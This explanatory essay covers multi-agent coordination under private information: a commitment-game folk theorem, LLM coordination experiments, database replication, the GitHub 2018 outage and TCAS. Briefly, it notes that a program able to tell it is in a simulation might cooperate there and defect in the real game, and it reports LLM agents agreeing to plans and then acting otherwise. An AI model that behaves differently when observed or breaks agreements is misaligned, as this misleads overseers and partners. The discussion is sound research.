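Françoise Forges studied what players can achieve if they have private information when they choose their commitments, and if those commitments can depend on one another. Her 2013 folk theorem describes all the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. As DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise it, those payoffs must be incentive compatible, meaning that they come from a plan under which no player would gain by misreporting what they know. The players can bind themselves to almost any joint plan, but they can't prove what they know, so the plan must give each of them a reason to tell the truth.

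If A's owner could show B a sensor log that nobody can forge, he would do so whenever there was a fault, because he gains 10 if both halves shut down. B could then take a missing log to mean that there was no fault. In this case, making verifiable disclosure possible is enough for B to learn whether there is a fault. Economists call the general pattern unravelling. Players with good news prove it, so others can infer that players who stay silent have none.

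### Proving one's strength without exposing a weak point

Unravelling can fail if proving one fact also reveals another. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. The army also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who assess the army's strength will also find the weak point.

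*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives formulas for the offers. Suppose country 2 is strong with probability 0.2, that it wins a war 70% of the time if strong and 30% if weak, and that fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts a share of 0.2. A strong one expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it refuses any share below 0.6.

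Country 1 could offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when country 2's army is weak and gets 0.2 from the war when the army is strong, which is 0.68 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and country 2 fights if its army is strong. The war wastes 0.2. If country 1 had known that the army was strong, it would have offered 0.6 and kept 0.4, twice what it gets by fighting.

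A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in, but country 1 would then know where to strike. Suppose that a sneak attack on the weak point earns 0.1 for country 1 and costs country 2 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place costs country 1 0.15. Country 1 would not attack without knowing the weak point, since it would lose on average. After an inspection it would attack for certain, and a strong country 2 would end up with 0.4 instead of 0.6. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though it could have proved its strength.

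Commitments alone do not help either. Suppose both countries want a plan that avoids war by giving country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A weak country 2 would claim to be strong, so the plan isn't incentive compatible, and Forges's theorem rules it out. They also couldn't agree on one share for both cases, because a strong country 2 would want at least 0.6, leaving country 1 with at most 0.4, and country 1 could get 0.52 on average by fighting every time.

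DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure depend on the other side's commitment. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's program commits it to offer the agreed share and not to attack the weak point. Country 1 makes the generous offer only if the inspectors confirm that country 2's army is strong. This lets a strong country 2 prove its strength safely and stops a weak one from pretending to be strong.

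### What the theorem says

In the general result, a player's type is everything they privately know at the start. DiGiovanni and Clifton call a set of payoffs feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on all the players' types and on a shared random signal, produces it on average. They call the set interim individually rational if each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them as harshly as possible without knowing that type.

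They prove that payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if they have these two properties, so incentive compatibility is no longer required. The possible outcomes include every efficient one, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

The proof constructs a device, an abstract version of a program, for each player. If all the players submit these devices, the devices disclose the players' types to one another, which lets them carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the other devices still disclose their players' types to each other, but not to the deviator. They then carry out the punishment, which by definition leaves the deviator no better off than the plan would have. Players can't lie about their types because disclosures are verifiable, and withholding a type brings punishment.

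The device has two functions, one that chooses an action and one that decides whether to disclose. Each player submits the same device whatever their type, so reading it does not reveal the type. It shows under what conditions the player will disclose, and the disclosure itself is a further step. Without that step, the players could still read each other's devices, but the model would be Forges's, where the plan must give everyone a reason to tell the truth. In the war example, country 1 learns from country 2's program when it may send inspectors, but it must still send them to learn country 2's type.

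The theorem does not predict which of the possible equilibria the countries will reach. If country 2 gets a share of 0.7 when strong and 0.3 when weak, country 1 averages 0.62, less than the 0.68 it gets without any disclosure. Country 1 would prefer to give shares of 0.65 and 0.2, which would raise its average to 0.71. Both plans satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the countries might still disagree about which to adopt.

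The two countries would not need conditional disclosure if the inspectors could measure the army's strength without finding the weak point. A strong country 2 would then have nothing to lose by admitting them, and ordinary unravelling would reveal country 2's strength. But DiGiovanni and Clifton show that in some games, players who can prove any part of what they know but cannot make disclosure conditional still end up in an inefficient equilibrium.

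### Turning the theorem into a program

The devices in the proof recognise only one another, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's program so that it decides both whether to disclose and how to act. The adapted program simulates the other players' programs and, if they disclose and play their parts in the plan, does the same.

As before, the program must sometimes cooperate without looking, or the simulations would never end. But it can't carry out its part of the plan until it knows everyone's type, so at that same moment the other programs must disclose their types without looking. DiGiovanni and Clifton arrange this with a shared random signal that all the copies use to decide when to stop. A program can't tell from the signal how deep it is in the chain of simulations. If it could tell it was in a simulation, it might cooperate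 there and defect in the real game.

Stopping at random can let a player gain slightly by deviating. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that this gain is at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by 1/(1 − ε)² − 1, where ε is the chance of stopping at each level. If ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff.

Players would also have to show that the code they share is the code that runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires, and they present it as an ideal to work towards. They suggest a secure box for AI agents that don't want to expose private information by sharing code. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other in full but can't act on the outside world. The copies then report to the original agents what to do and disclose, as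 determined by the devices. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

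## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the proofs and models so far reason perfectly and know the whole joint protocol, but language models do neither. A pair of language models can fail to coordinate because no channel could carry a fact that one of them needed, or because they used an available channel badly. Better reasoning can fix the second failure but, if the claim is right, not the first. An experiment must therefore distinguish the two failures to test the claim.

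### Copies that share every fact

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, measured how well copies of a model coordinate without messages. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model, showed it the payoff table and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round. Thirteen models played two-player games with two to ten actions per player, and eleven of them also played games between small teams, for about 53,000 plays in all. The researchers rotated the action labels because a model that always picks the first option on a list would otherwise seem to be coordinating.

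A score of 0 means the copies earned what they would get in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. If a game has several equilibria, the one used for the score of 0 is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest joint payoff, which is sometimes easy to beat. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they take a risk together, but each can secure a smaller reward by playing safe. Taking the risk together and playing safe together are both equilibria, so a pair scores 1 just for choosing the better one.

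Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The remaining eleven models were much smaller, and their scores depended more on the type of game than on model size. They generally did better when the copies had to match, because two copies tend to choose the same option.

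That tendency hurts copies that have to choose differently. Three of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst possible result. Suppose there are two actions and each copy independently picks the first with probability *p*. They choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a half. In the simplest version of the game, the equilibrium also gives a half, so two copies that have identical instructions and randomize independently cannot score above 0. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies must have differed in some way. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, although they also write that the copies had no player index to break the tie. If the prompts did reveal the roles, the copies could have followed a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second." Each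 copy could infer the other's role from its own, so they would not need to communicate.

Coordination was much worse in the team games, which had four to six agents. With three actions to choose from, almost every model scored below the baseline in almost every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so nobody knows whether those models would have done better.

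The experiment also can't show why the copies cooperated. Every copy learned that it was facing its own model, so there is no comparison with copies that thought they were facing a stranger. A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be following Hofstadter's argument about identical reasoners, or it may cooperate with everyone.

Neither copy had private information in these games. Both had the payoff table, and each lacked only the other's choice, which it could predict by knowing the other's strategy. The high scores are good evidence that mutual prediction works when both agents face the same situation, but they aren't evidence about the plant, where only A has seen the fault.

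In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on the kind of coordination that Schelling's couple achieved in the department store, using games in which players succeed by choosing whatever stands out to everyone. The models often matched or outperformed people, and simple strategies improved their results without further training. But the researchers warn against assuming that models share people's cultural and perceptual background, so what stands out to a model may not stand out to a person. Common training is therefore a better basis for coordination between two copies of a model than between a copy and its user.

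Messages can help even when every fact about the game is public. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) cites a study by Madmoun in which a one-word channel raised cooperation in a stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%. Such a word can only tell the partner what the sender is about to do. In Sinishaw and colleagues' stag hunts, two of the smaller models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 without messages. Better prediction can therefore sometimes replace a message about the sender's own choice.

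### Exchanging conclusions or observations

Agents that hold different facts need to choose what to tell each other. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which a natural choice, sharing probability estimates, fails completely. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. All four combinations are equally likely. If the agents tell each other the connector types, both know whether the delivery matches the order. If each instead reports its honest estimate of the probability that the connectors match, both say 50% whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything.

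In a larger version of the experiment, the product's capacity and temperature rating must also meet the order's requirements. The test used 60 of the 64 combinations. When the agents exchanged estimates and a formula combined them, the decision was right in 44 of the 60 cases. When a model received the agents' facts and made the decision, it was right in all 60. The two main models, from the Qwen family, had calculated their estimates exactly, so better reasoning by the agents would not have raised the score of 44.

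A score of 44 is about what a team would get by ignoring the product. Under the task's rules, 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so a team that always answered "incompatible" would be right on the other 46, or 72% of the time. Agents that exchanged honest estimates were right 73% of the time, about the same as this base rate.

Chu and Shen can calculate in advance how much agents lose by exchanging estimates instead of facts. They compare the uncertainty left after the agents hear each other's exact estimates with the uncertainty left after they hear all the facts. In nine versions of another task, the calculated and measured penalties for the larger Qwen model differed by at most 0.02, on a scale where answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives a penalty of 0.69.

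Sometimes, though, the agents' estimates are enough to work out the exact answer. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. A public inspection that is right 75% of the time finds a fault, and so do three agents' private sensors, each right 70% of the time. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each agent's own reading multiplies those odds by 7/3, so each reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Averaging the reports would give 87.5% again and ignore that three separate readings agree. Multiplying the three odds would give 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same answer someone with all the readings would reach. Both Qwen models recovered the exact answer in this way for all 32 patterns of readings that Chu and Shen tried.

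The receiver can undo the double counting only because it knows how each agent arrived at its number. If different observations lead to different conclusions, a receiver that knows the other agents' strategies can work out from their conclusions what they observed, but this condition does not hold for the connectors.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, take this further with a puzzle in which probabilities carry everything and recommendations carry almost nothing. Three coins, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each come up +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

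0.5 + 0.2*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.1*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1. Alice averages over Bob's coin and says 0.7. Bob sees from this that her first coin is +1, adds his own and says 0.55. Alice can now tell that his coin is −1, so she says 0.45, which is the correct probability, and the pair answers "no". If they can say only "yes" or "no", Alice begins with "yes". Bob works out her first coin, but his evidence is too weak to change the answer, so he also says "yes". He would have said "yes" whichever way his coin had landed, so Alice learns nothing and says "yes" again. The pair gets stuck like this and gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, however many times they repeat their recommendations.

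This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on small mazes in which two agents each saw half of the squares. For three of the models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and the fourth gained only a little. The researchers then trained a small program to correct each model's stated probabilities, so that moves given a 70% chance would be correct about 70% of the time. The corrected probabilities at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. But some of this gain had little to do with the agents' observations. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for one model a crude rule that discouraged the other two moves did about as well as the trained correction.

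When two models received each other's entire responses, including the reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, although one of them could solve over 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze. They did worse than when they exchanged a few well-corrected numbers.

### Asking before answering

Chu and Shen's lookup task separates the effect of how much the agents can communicate from the effect of which agent can speak. One agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of *K* error codes, and the other knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual may speak, its message has to cover all *K* codes.

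Without errors, this takes *K* bits, by the same kind of counting as for the two copies' calendars. There are 2ᴷ possible manuals, and no two of them can share a message, because they differ on at least one code. The number of bits still grows in proportion to *K* if the agents can use shared random numbers and accept occasional mistakes. If the other agent may speak first, it names the code, which takes log₂ *K* bits (rounded up), and one more bit carries the answer:

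| Codes in the manual | Bits if only the manual's holder speaks | Bits if the other agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 |

Exactly half of the entries in Chu and Shen's manuals were "yes", which lowers the bounds in the middle column slightly, to 61 bits for 64 codes. These bounds also assume that each agent knows the other's strategy.

In the experiment, all messages together could contain at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). With both Qwen models, agents that asked first were right in all 100 cases. When a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, the answer was right in 74. The rule sent seven entries, which included the right one in only 29 cases, so most of the other correct answers must have been guesses. Both methods were right every time when everyone could see the code from the start, so the advantage of asking came from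 the code being private. Agents that exchanged probability estimates were right in 52 of 100 cases, about what one would expect without any communication, since both agents' estimates were always 50%.

The advantage also depended on how the agents wrote their messages. The fixed rule spelled out each entry separately. Chu and Shen then had a program pack the manual into a string of digits, each covering four entries. A manual with 64 codes now took about 30 tokens, so it fit within the limit and the question became unnecessary. The model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. This does not contradict the bound on how much a message can hold, because a token can carry more than ten bits and the first format held far less than the bound allows.

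### When the message arrives and the answer is still wrong

A manual with 1,024 codes took up about 250 tokens in packed form. One of the Qwen models received the whole manual and the code but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It had to find the right digit in a long string and decode it. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens without changing the prompts, it answered all 25 correctly. The model had already observed everything it needed, so more reasoning was enough to fix its errors.

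Asking first also gave 25 out of 25, with only 28 tokens of messages, but it took three model calls instead of one and about eight times as much total computation. A designer who pays for computation may therefore prefer the long message and accept a few errors.

Other failures happened because the sender left something out. In a smaller test with Gemma, a model from Google, the agent that knew the code failed to pass it on in 32 of 50 cases, usually because it sent an empty message. Asking first gave 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for the fixed rule. In all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the deciding model, it answered correctly. The smaller Qwen model sometimes made the same mistake. All 18 of its errors in the turn-taking exchanges came when the code had not arrived, and in 17 of them it answered with complete certainty.

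The model that has to decide cannot distinguish an empty message from a failed connection. An outside observer can tell them apart by checking what the sender knew and what it was able to send. Chu and Shen do this by recording which facts arrive, then giving the same model all the facts and checking whether it answers correctly. When agents discussed the product's specifications in turn, the two Qwen models made 17 errors in total. In every case, the model lacked a fact it needed for the decision and answered correctly when given all the facts. The instructions partly caused these errors by advising the first speaker to send at most two facts when it needed to send three.

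### Groups that leave facts unsaid

In those tasks, the agents know roughly what their partners are missing. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) removed that advantage in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also has a fact of their own. Together, the private facts show that another option is right. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

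In one example, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work this out from its own information.

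Li and colleagues collected 65 tasks like this in a benchmark called HiddenBench and tested 15 models. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups whose members held different facts and discussed them before choosing. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy when it worked alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

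The benchmark's design explains part of the contrast. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which GPT-4.1 agents nearly always succeeded when given all the facts and nearly always failed when given only their own share. But they did not select tasks by how agents performed after several rounds of discussion over a working channel. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a private fact once someone had mentioned it, but mostly failed to mention their own facts or ask for other agents' facts.

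People have the same difficulty, though perhaps to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, people who each had only their own share of the facts were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, and groups were right 38.5% of the time afterwards. People given all the facts were right 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed about half of the gap. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% afterwards and 73.3% with all the facts, so discussion closed a little under a third of the gap. Three tasks are too few for a firm comparison.

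In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 25 years of hidden-profile studies of human groups. According to a summary of that work by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups spent far more time on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only one member had. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

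Babu and colleagues built a discussion controller that reads the public transcript and the agents' current estimates, then decides which agent should speak and what to ask of it. It may tell an agent to challenge the leading answer, to explain why it disagrees, or to share a fact that nobody has mentioned. The controller supplies no facts of its own. Before choosing a request, it tries out the alternatives and compares how the discussion would continue, which takes extra computation.

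The best version was also the simplest, a set of fixed rules. On HiddenBench, it averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in turn and about 70% when agents had all the facts from the start and did not discuss them. Of the controller's requests, asking a quiet agent to share its facts helped most. Li and colleagues also report that lightly structuring the discussion improved results substantially.

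The real gain may be smaller than these figures. Babu and colleagues took the comparison scores from earlier work on all 65 tasks, but their own scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they tested the controller on only 45. Still, the improvement is too large to come from that difference alone, and it fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis. An agent asked for an unmentioned fact also learns that the others may lack something it knows, which the HiddenBench instructions do not mention.

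Knowing what to tell a partner is also harder than writing a good message. *CRAFT* (2026), a test of 15 models, gives three agents different flat views of the same three-dimensional target. Larger models did not reliably coordinate better, and agents that wrote good messages did not always form better teams. Some groups fell into "correction spirals".

### With and without talk

Yao and colleagues designed a game that is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim. Two agents buy resources from a common pool to complete projects, and each agent's projects are private. If they ask for more of a resource than the pool contains, both get nothing. Each agent may send up to five messages before they buy, and they play four rounds. Yao and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and they also ran the game without messages, with pairs of the same model.

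The table shows how much of the best possible joint reward the pairs earned on average:

| How far the agents' goals fit together | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conflict | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Some conflict | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| No conflict | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Messages helped a great deal, even when the agents' goals were fully compatible, because there were often several good plans and the agents had to choose the same one. Agents that predicted each other better might also get the gain from choosing the same plan. The experiment does not separate this gain from that of learning about the other agent's projects.

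Yao and colleagues separated the value of the private facts from the value of talking about them by giving both agents the full list of projects before the conversation began. They tested this only with pairs made up of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. With the list, these pairs' share of the best possible reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but they found the best joint plan no more often than without it (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9%). They also became more likely to repeat a poor plan from the previous round. In about one round in seven, with or without the list, an agent agreed to a plan and then did something else. These agents had all the facts they needed and could talk, so the remaining losses came from how they used the facts and the conversation.

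Pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model when the goals conflicted strongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best reward, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each was paired with itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in the agents' behavior help. This fits Sinishaw and colleagues' finding that copies of the smaller models often clash when they have to take different actions. These results are a reason not to assume that similarity helps in every task.

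Two further experiments changed only the messages between agents. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that removing communication lowered the coordination scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B more than removing their written notes or their reasoning did. Removing communication had a smaller and less consistent effect on their general progress. *GenCoord* changed what the messages said. In its workcell, an agent that has to guess between two equally likely processing modes succeeds at most half the time. With correct replies from its partner, a DeepSeek model succeeded in 419 of 480 trials. When *GenCoord* replaced each reply with one for the wrong mode, the model succeeded in none, although it carried out all 403 agreements it reached. A false message was therefore worse than no message would have been, because the agent acted on it.

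### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments gives a private trigger to copies that know each other's strategies and then compares their behavior with and without a communication channel. No other published experiment seems to do this, but new papers on teams of language models appear often, and one may have been overlooked.

In Sinishaw and colleagues' experiment, the copies know they are facing themselves but have no private information to act on. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, the agents run the same model and hold private facts, but a single model makes the final decision, so the agents do not have to act together. Yao and colleagues' pairs have private projects and play with and without messages, but they are not told how their partner reasons, and their interests partly conflict. After every round, they also see what their partner bought, so purchases can carry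 information from the second round onwards even when the agents cannot talk.

The plant example could be tested with two copies of a language model. Each would receive the payoff table, the fault rate and both copies' instructions. In half of the runs, A's prompt would report a fault, but B's prompt would be the same whether or not there was a fault. In some pairs A could send one message, and in others there would be no channel. Some copies would know that their partner was a copy with the same instructions, and others would think it was a stranger. If the claim is right, then without a message B will shut down equally often with and without a fault, whatever it knows about A. When A does send a message, knowing A's strategy should help B interpret it.

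The prediction about B is hardly in doubt, because a model that receives the same prompt in both cases gives the same distribution of answers. A consistent difference would probably mean that the set-up had leaked information about the fault to B, perhaps through shared memory. A small leak would be hard to detect. If B shut down 20% of the time without a fault and 25% of the time with one, the researchers would need about 1,100 runs of each kind to have a good chance of noticing.

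A's behavior is much less clear. When A sees a fault and can't report it, it should keep its half running, because B will keep running too and shutting down alone loses 5. But A might reason that B, as its copy, thinks the same way and will also shut down. That reasoning is correct in Sinishaw and colleagues' matching games, where both copies see the same thing, but wrong in the plant, where only A has seen the fault. HiddenBench gives some reason to expect this mistake, since its agents often failed to consider that others might not know what they knew. If models make it, telling them that their partner is a copy could lower their payoff when only one of them has seen the trigger.

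## Systems in use that run the same program in several places

Long before language models existed, engineers had to coordinate copies of one program running in different places, as in replicated databases and the collision-avoidance computers in airliners. In both systems, designers fixed the rules for all the copies, so each copy has the others' rules. These systems can't replace a controlled experiment, because nobody switches off the link between two airliners to measure its effect. But they show which communication channels engineers thought worth building, and sometimes what happened when a channel broke.

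### Copies of a database

A service that keeps its data on one machine goes down when that machine stops, so companies usually run several copies of the service. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, explains the standard method. Schneider's state machine is a program with some stored data and a set of commands that change the data or produce output. Its output depends only on the sequence of requests it processes, not on time or anything else in the system. If all the copies start with the same data and process the same requests in the same order, they produce the same output, and any copy can stand in for another.

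The order of the requests matters as much as their content. Suppose two copies of a bank's database each hold an account with $100. One request deposits $50 and another adds 10% interest. A copy that processes the deposit first ends with $165, and a copy that processes the interest first ends with $160. Both copies have run the program correctly. Each could work out what the other would do with either order, but it can't tell which order the other received.

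Schneider therefore requires that every working copy receive every request, and that all of them process the requests in the same order. Knowing the program can make the second requirement easier to meet. Two deposits give the same balance in either order, so the copies needn't agree on which came first. In Schneider's example, the copies count votes and announce the first candidate to reach a threshold. If the threshold is more than half the voters and nobody votes twice, only one candidate can reach it. The order of the votes then makes no difference, but the copies must still receive them.

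Numbering the requests isn't enough to make every copy process them in the same order, because a copy could process request 7 while request 5 is still on its way. In one of Schneider's solutions, every client (a program that makes requests) sends a request from time to time, even an empty one. A copy processes request 7 only once it has received a higher-numbered request from every client that is still running. If the machines have synchronised clocks and there is a known limit on how long messages take, a copy can wait that long instead.

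Schneider describes a program that adjusts equipment according to a sensor reading. If each copy of the program read the sensor itself, its output would depend on how fast it was running, and the copies could diverge. He instead has a separate client read the sensor and send the value to all the copies as a request. When several clients each read their own sensor, they read at slightly different moments and report different values. If at most *t* of them can be faulty, the copies can collect 2*t* + 1 readings and use the median, which always lies within the range of the correct ones. In the plant, Schneider's approach would mean sending A's sensor reading to both A and B before either acted on it.

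In practice, machines use protocols such as Paxos and Raft to agree on the order of requests. Bieniusa's *Programming Distributed Systems* teaches Raft for this purpose. In Raft, the machines elect a leader by majority vote, the leader puts the requests in order, and a request becomes final once a majority of the machines have stored it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, and a machine won't vote for a candidate whose records are less complete than its own, so a new leader always has every final request. Schneider cites a 1985 proof that if messages can take arbitrarily long, a deterministic protocol can't guarantee that the machines will reach agreement, even if only one of them might halt. Paxos and Raft therefore don't guarantee progress, and the machines wait when too few of them can reach each other.

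Engineers have long used protocols to keep copies of a program in agreement. Liskov, a computer scientist at MIT, describes one from the 1980s for machines that crash and another from the late 1990s for machines that misbehave in any way, both meant for practical use. These protocols are good evidence that identical code isn't enough to keep copies identical, but much weaker evidence of how badly the copies would do without agreement. Some large services let their copies differ for a while and merge the differences later, which works well when the order of requests rarely matters.

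### The GitHub outage of October 2018

GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, had an outage in which copies of its data stopped matching. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that routine work to replace failing optical equipment cut the connection between the company's main East Coast data center and its East Coast network hub at 22:52 UTC. The connection came back 43 seconds later.

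GitHub stored data such as issues and pull requests in groups of databases. In each group, one database (the primary) accepted changes and the others copied them. A tool called Orchestrator chose the primaries, and its nodes used Raft to agree. During the break, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other and formed a majority. They made West Coast databases the new primaries, and when the connection returned, GitHub's applications began sending changes there.

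GitHub's old primary databases on the East Coast had accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest database groups had 954 of these changes. Each coast now held changes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back. The West Coast had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes by the time engineers were deciding what to do. Many applications in the East couldn't handle the delay of sending most of their database calls across the country, so the service was unusable for many people.

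GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer outage. It paused some services, restored multi-terabyte databases from backups and waited for the copies to catch up. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about two thousand times as long as the break. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although it was still reconciling the last few seconds of East Coast changes by hand.

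The agreement protocol worked. GitHub says that Orchestrator "behaved as configured", and its nodes never disagreed about which coast was in charge, but the protocol did not cover the changes themselves. The East Coast databases could accept a change before the West had a copy, and the West Coast machines could not work out what users had typed there in those seconds from what they knew about the East's software. Requiring the West to confirm every change first would have prevented this, but it would also have added the cross-country delay that the applications turned out to be unable to handle.

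The missing channel explains only part of the 24 hours, because a better rule for what to do during a break would have prevented most of the harm. If Orchestrator had waited a minute, the connection would have returned and each database would have had a single history. GitHub's first remedy, which stopped Orchestrator from moving a primary to another region, changed the joint protocol but added no channel. The incident also doesn't show how well the two coasts would have worked if engineers had designed them from the start to run without a link. GitHub had never seen an internal break of that size, so it had no earlier case for comparison.

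### Two aircraft avoiding each other

Unlike copies of a database, which must all do the same thing, two aircraft on a collision course usually have to do different things, since they may still collide if both climb. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that handles this without help from air traffic control. The FAA, which regulates aviation in the United States, describes the system in a 2011 booklet.

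Each aircraft's computer queries the transponders (automatic radio responders) of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. When it predicts a dangerous approach, it models both a climb and a descent by its own aircraft. It generally tells the pilot to take the direction that gives more vertical separation, though it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude when it can. The computers in both aircraft follow this logic, but each works from its own measurements.

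Each computer also sends the other a message every second while the warning lasts. The message gives the direction it has chosen as a restriction on the other aircraft, so a computer that has chosen to climb limits the other to descending. Before choosing, each computer checks for such a message and, if it has one, normally takes the direction opposite to the sender's. If no message has come, it chooses from the geometry, as it would if the other aircraft had no TCAS. Repeating the message every second is the same remedy that A used in the plant when messages could get lost. Neither computer waits for confirmation that its message arrived before giving its advice.

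Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses a direction first, and the other then chooses the opposite one. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. They detect this conflict from the messages they exchange, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses. Each address is unique, so only one aircraft reverses. If both did, they would be in conflict again.

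Addresses and a fixed rule alone would not be enough for the aircraft. If the one with the higher address always descended, two copies of the program would never choose the same direction, and neither would need to announce its choice. But the rule would sometimes send the higher aircraft down through the altitude of the lower one. It would also leave out information available to only one aircraft. Some aircraft can't climb well at high altitude or with their flaps extended, so their TCAS doesn't instruct them to climb then. TCAS also never instructs a pilot to descend close to the ground. An aircraft that couldn't follow the fixed rule would have to signal that to the other.

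After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, engineers worked on collision-avoidance systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, these proved impractical, partly because the two aircraft needed compatible maneuvers, which "require a high-integrity communications link". This is the most direct field evidence for the claim in any of these cases, but the FAA wrote its summary decades after the 1950s and 1960s equipment it describes, and it gives no figures for how often the uncoordinated designs would have failed.

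Safety studies found that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, even though it causes a few itself. These studies compared flying with and without TCAS, so they don't separate the value of the messages from the value of tracking the other aircraft. TCAS also gives advice about aircraft that have an altitude-reporting transponder but no TCAS, without receiving any statement of intent from them. It gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder.

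Messages about intent have a weakness too, because they report what the computer chose, and the pilot may do something else. In 2001 two aircraft nearly collided over Japan, and in 2002 two collided near Überlingen in Germany. The FAA notes that in each case pilots maneuvered against the advice on their displays. The two computers had selected compatible directions, and each continued to give advice based on the assumption that the other aircraft would follow its own. A later version of TCAS monitors the actual flight paths for signs that only one pilot is complying, and it can then reverse its advice. This was a failure of prediction, because the computers' strategy for the other aircraft didn't account for its pilot. The designers corrected it by making better use of what the computers could observe.

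### Failures in teams of language models

Agents in products built on language models often run the same model, but they have no rules as strict as those of TCAS. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines runs of seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents and sorts the failures into 14 types. Expert annotators agreed closely on the types, and a language model then applied these labels to most of the 1,642 recorded runs.

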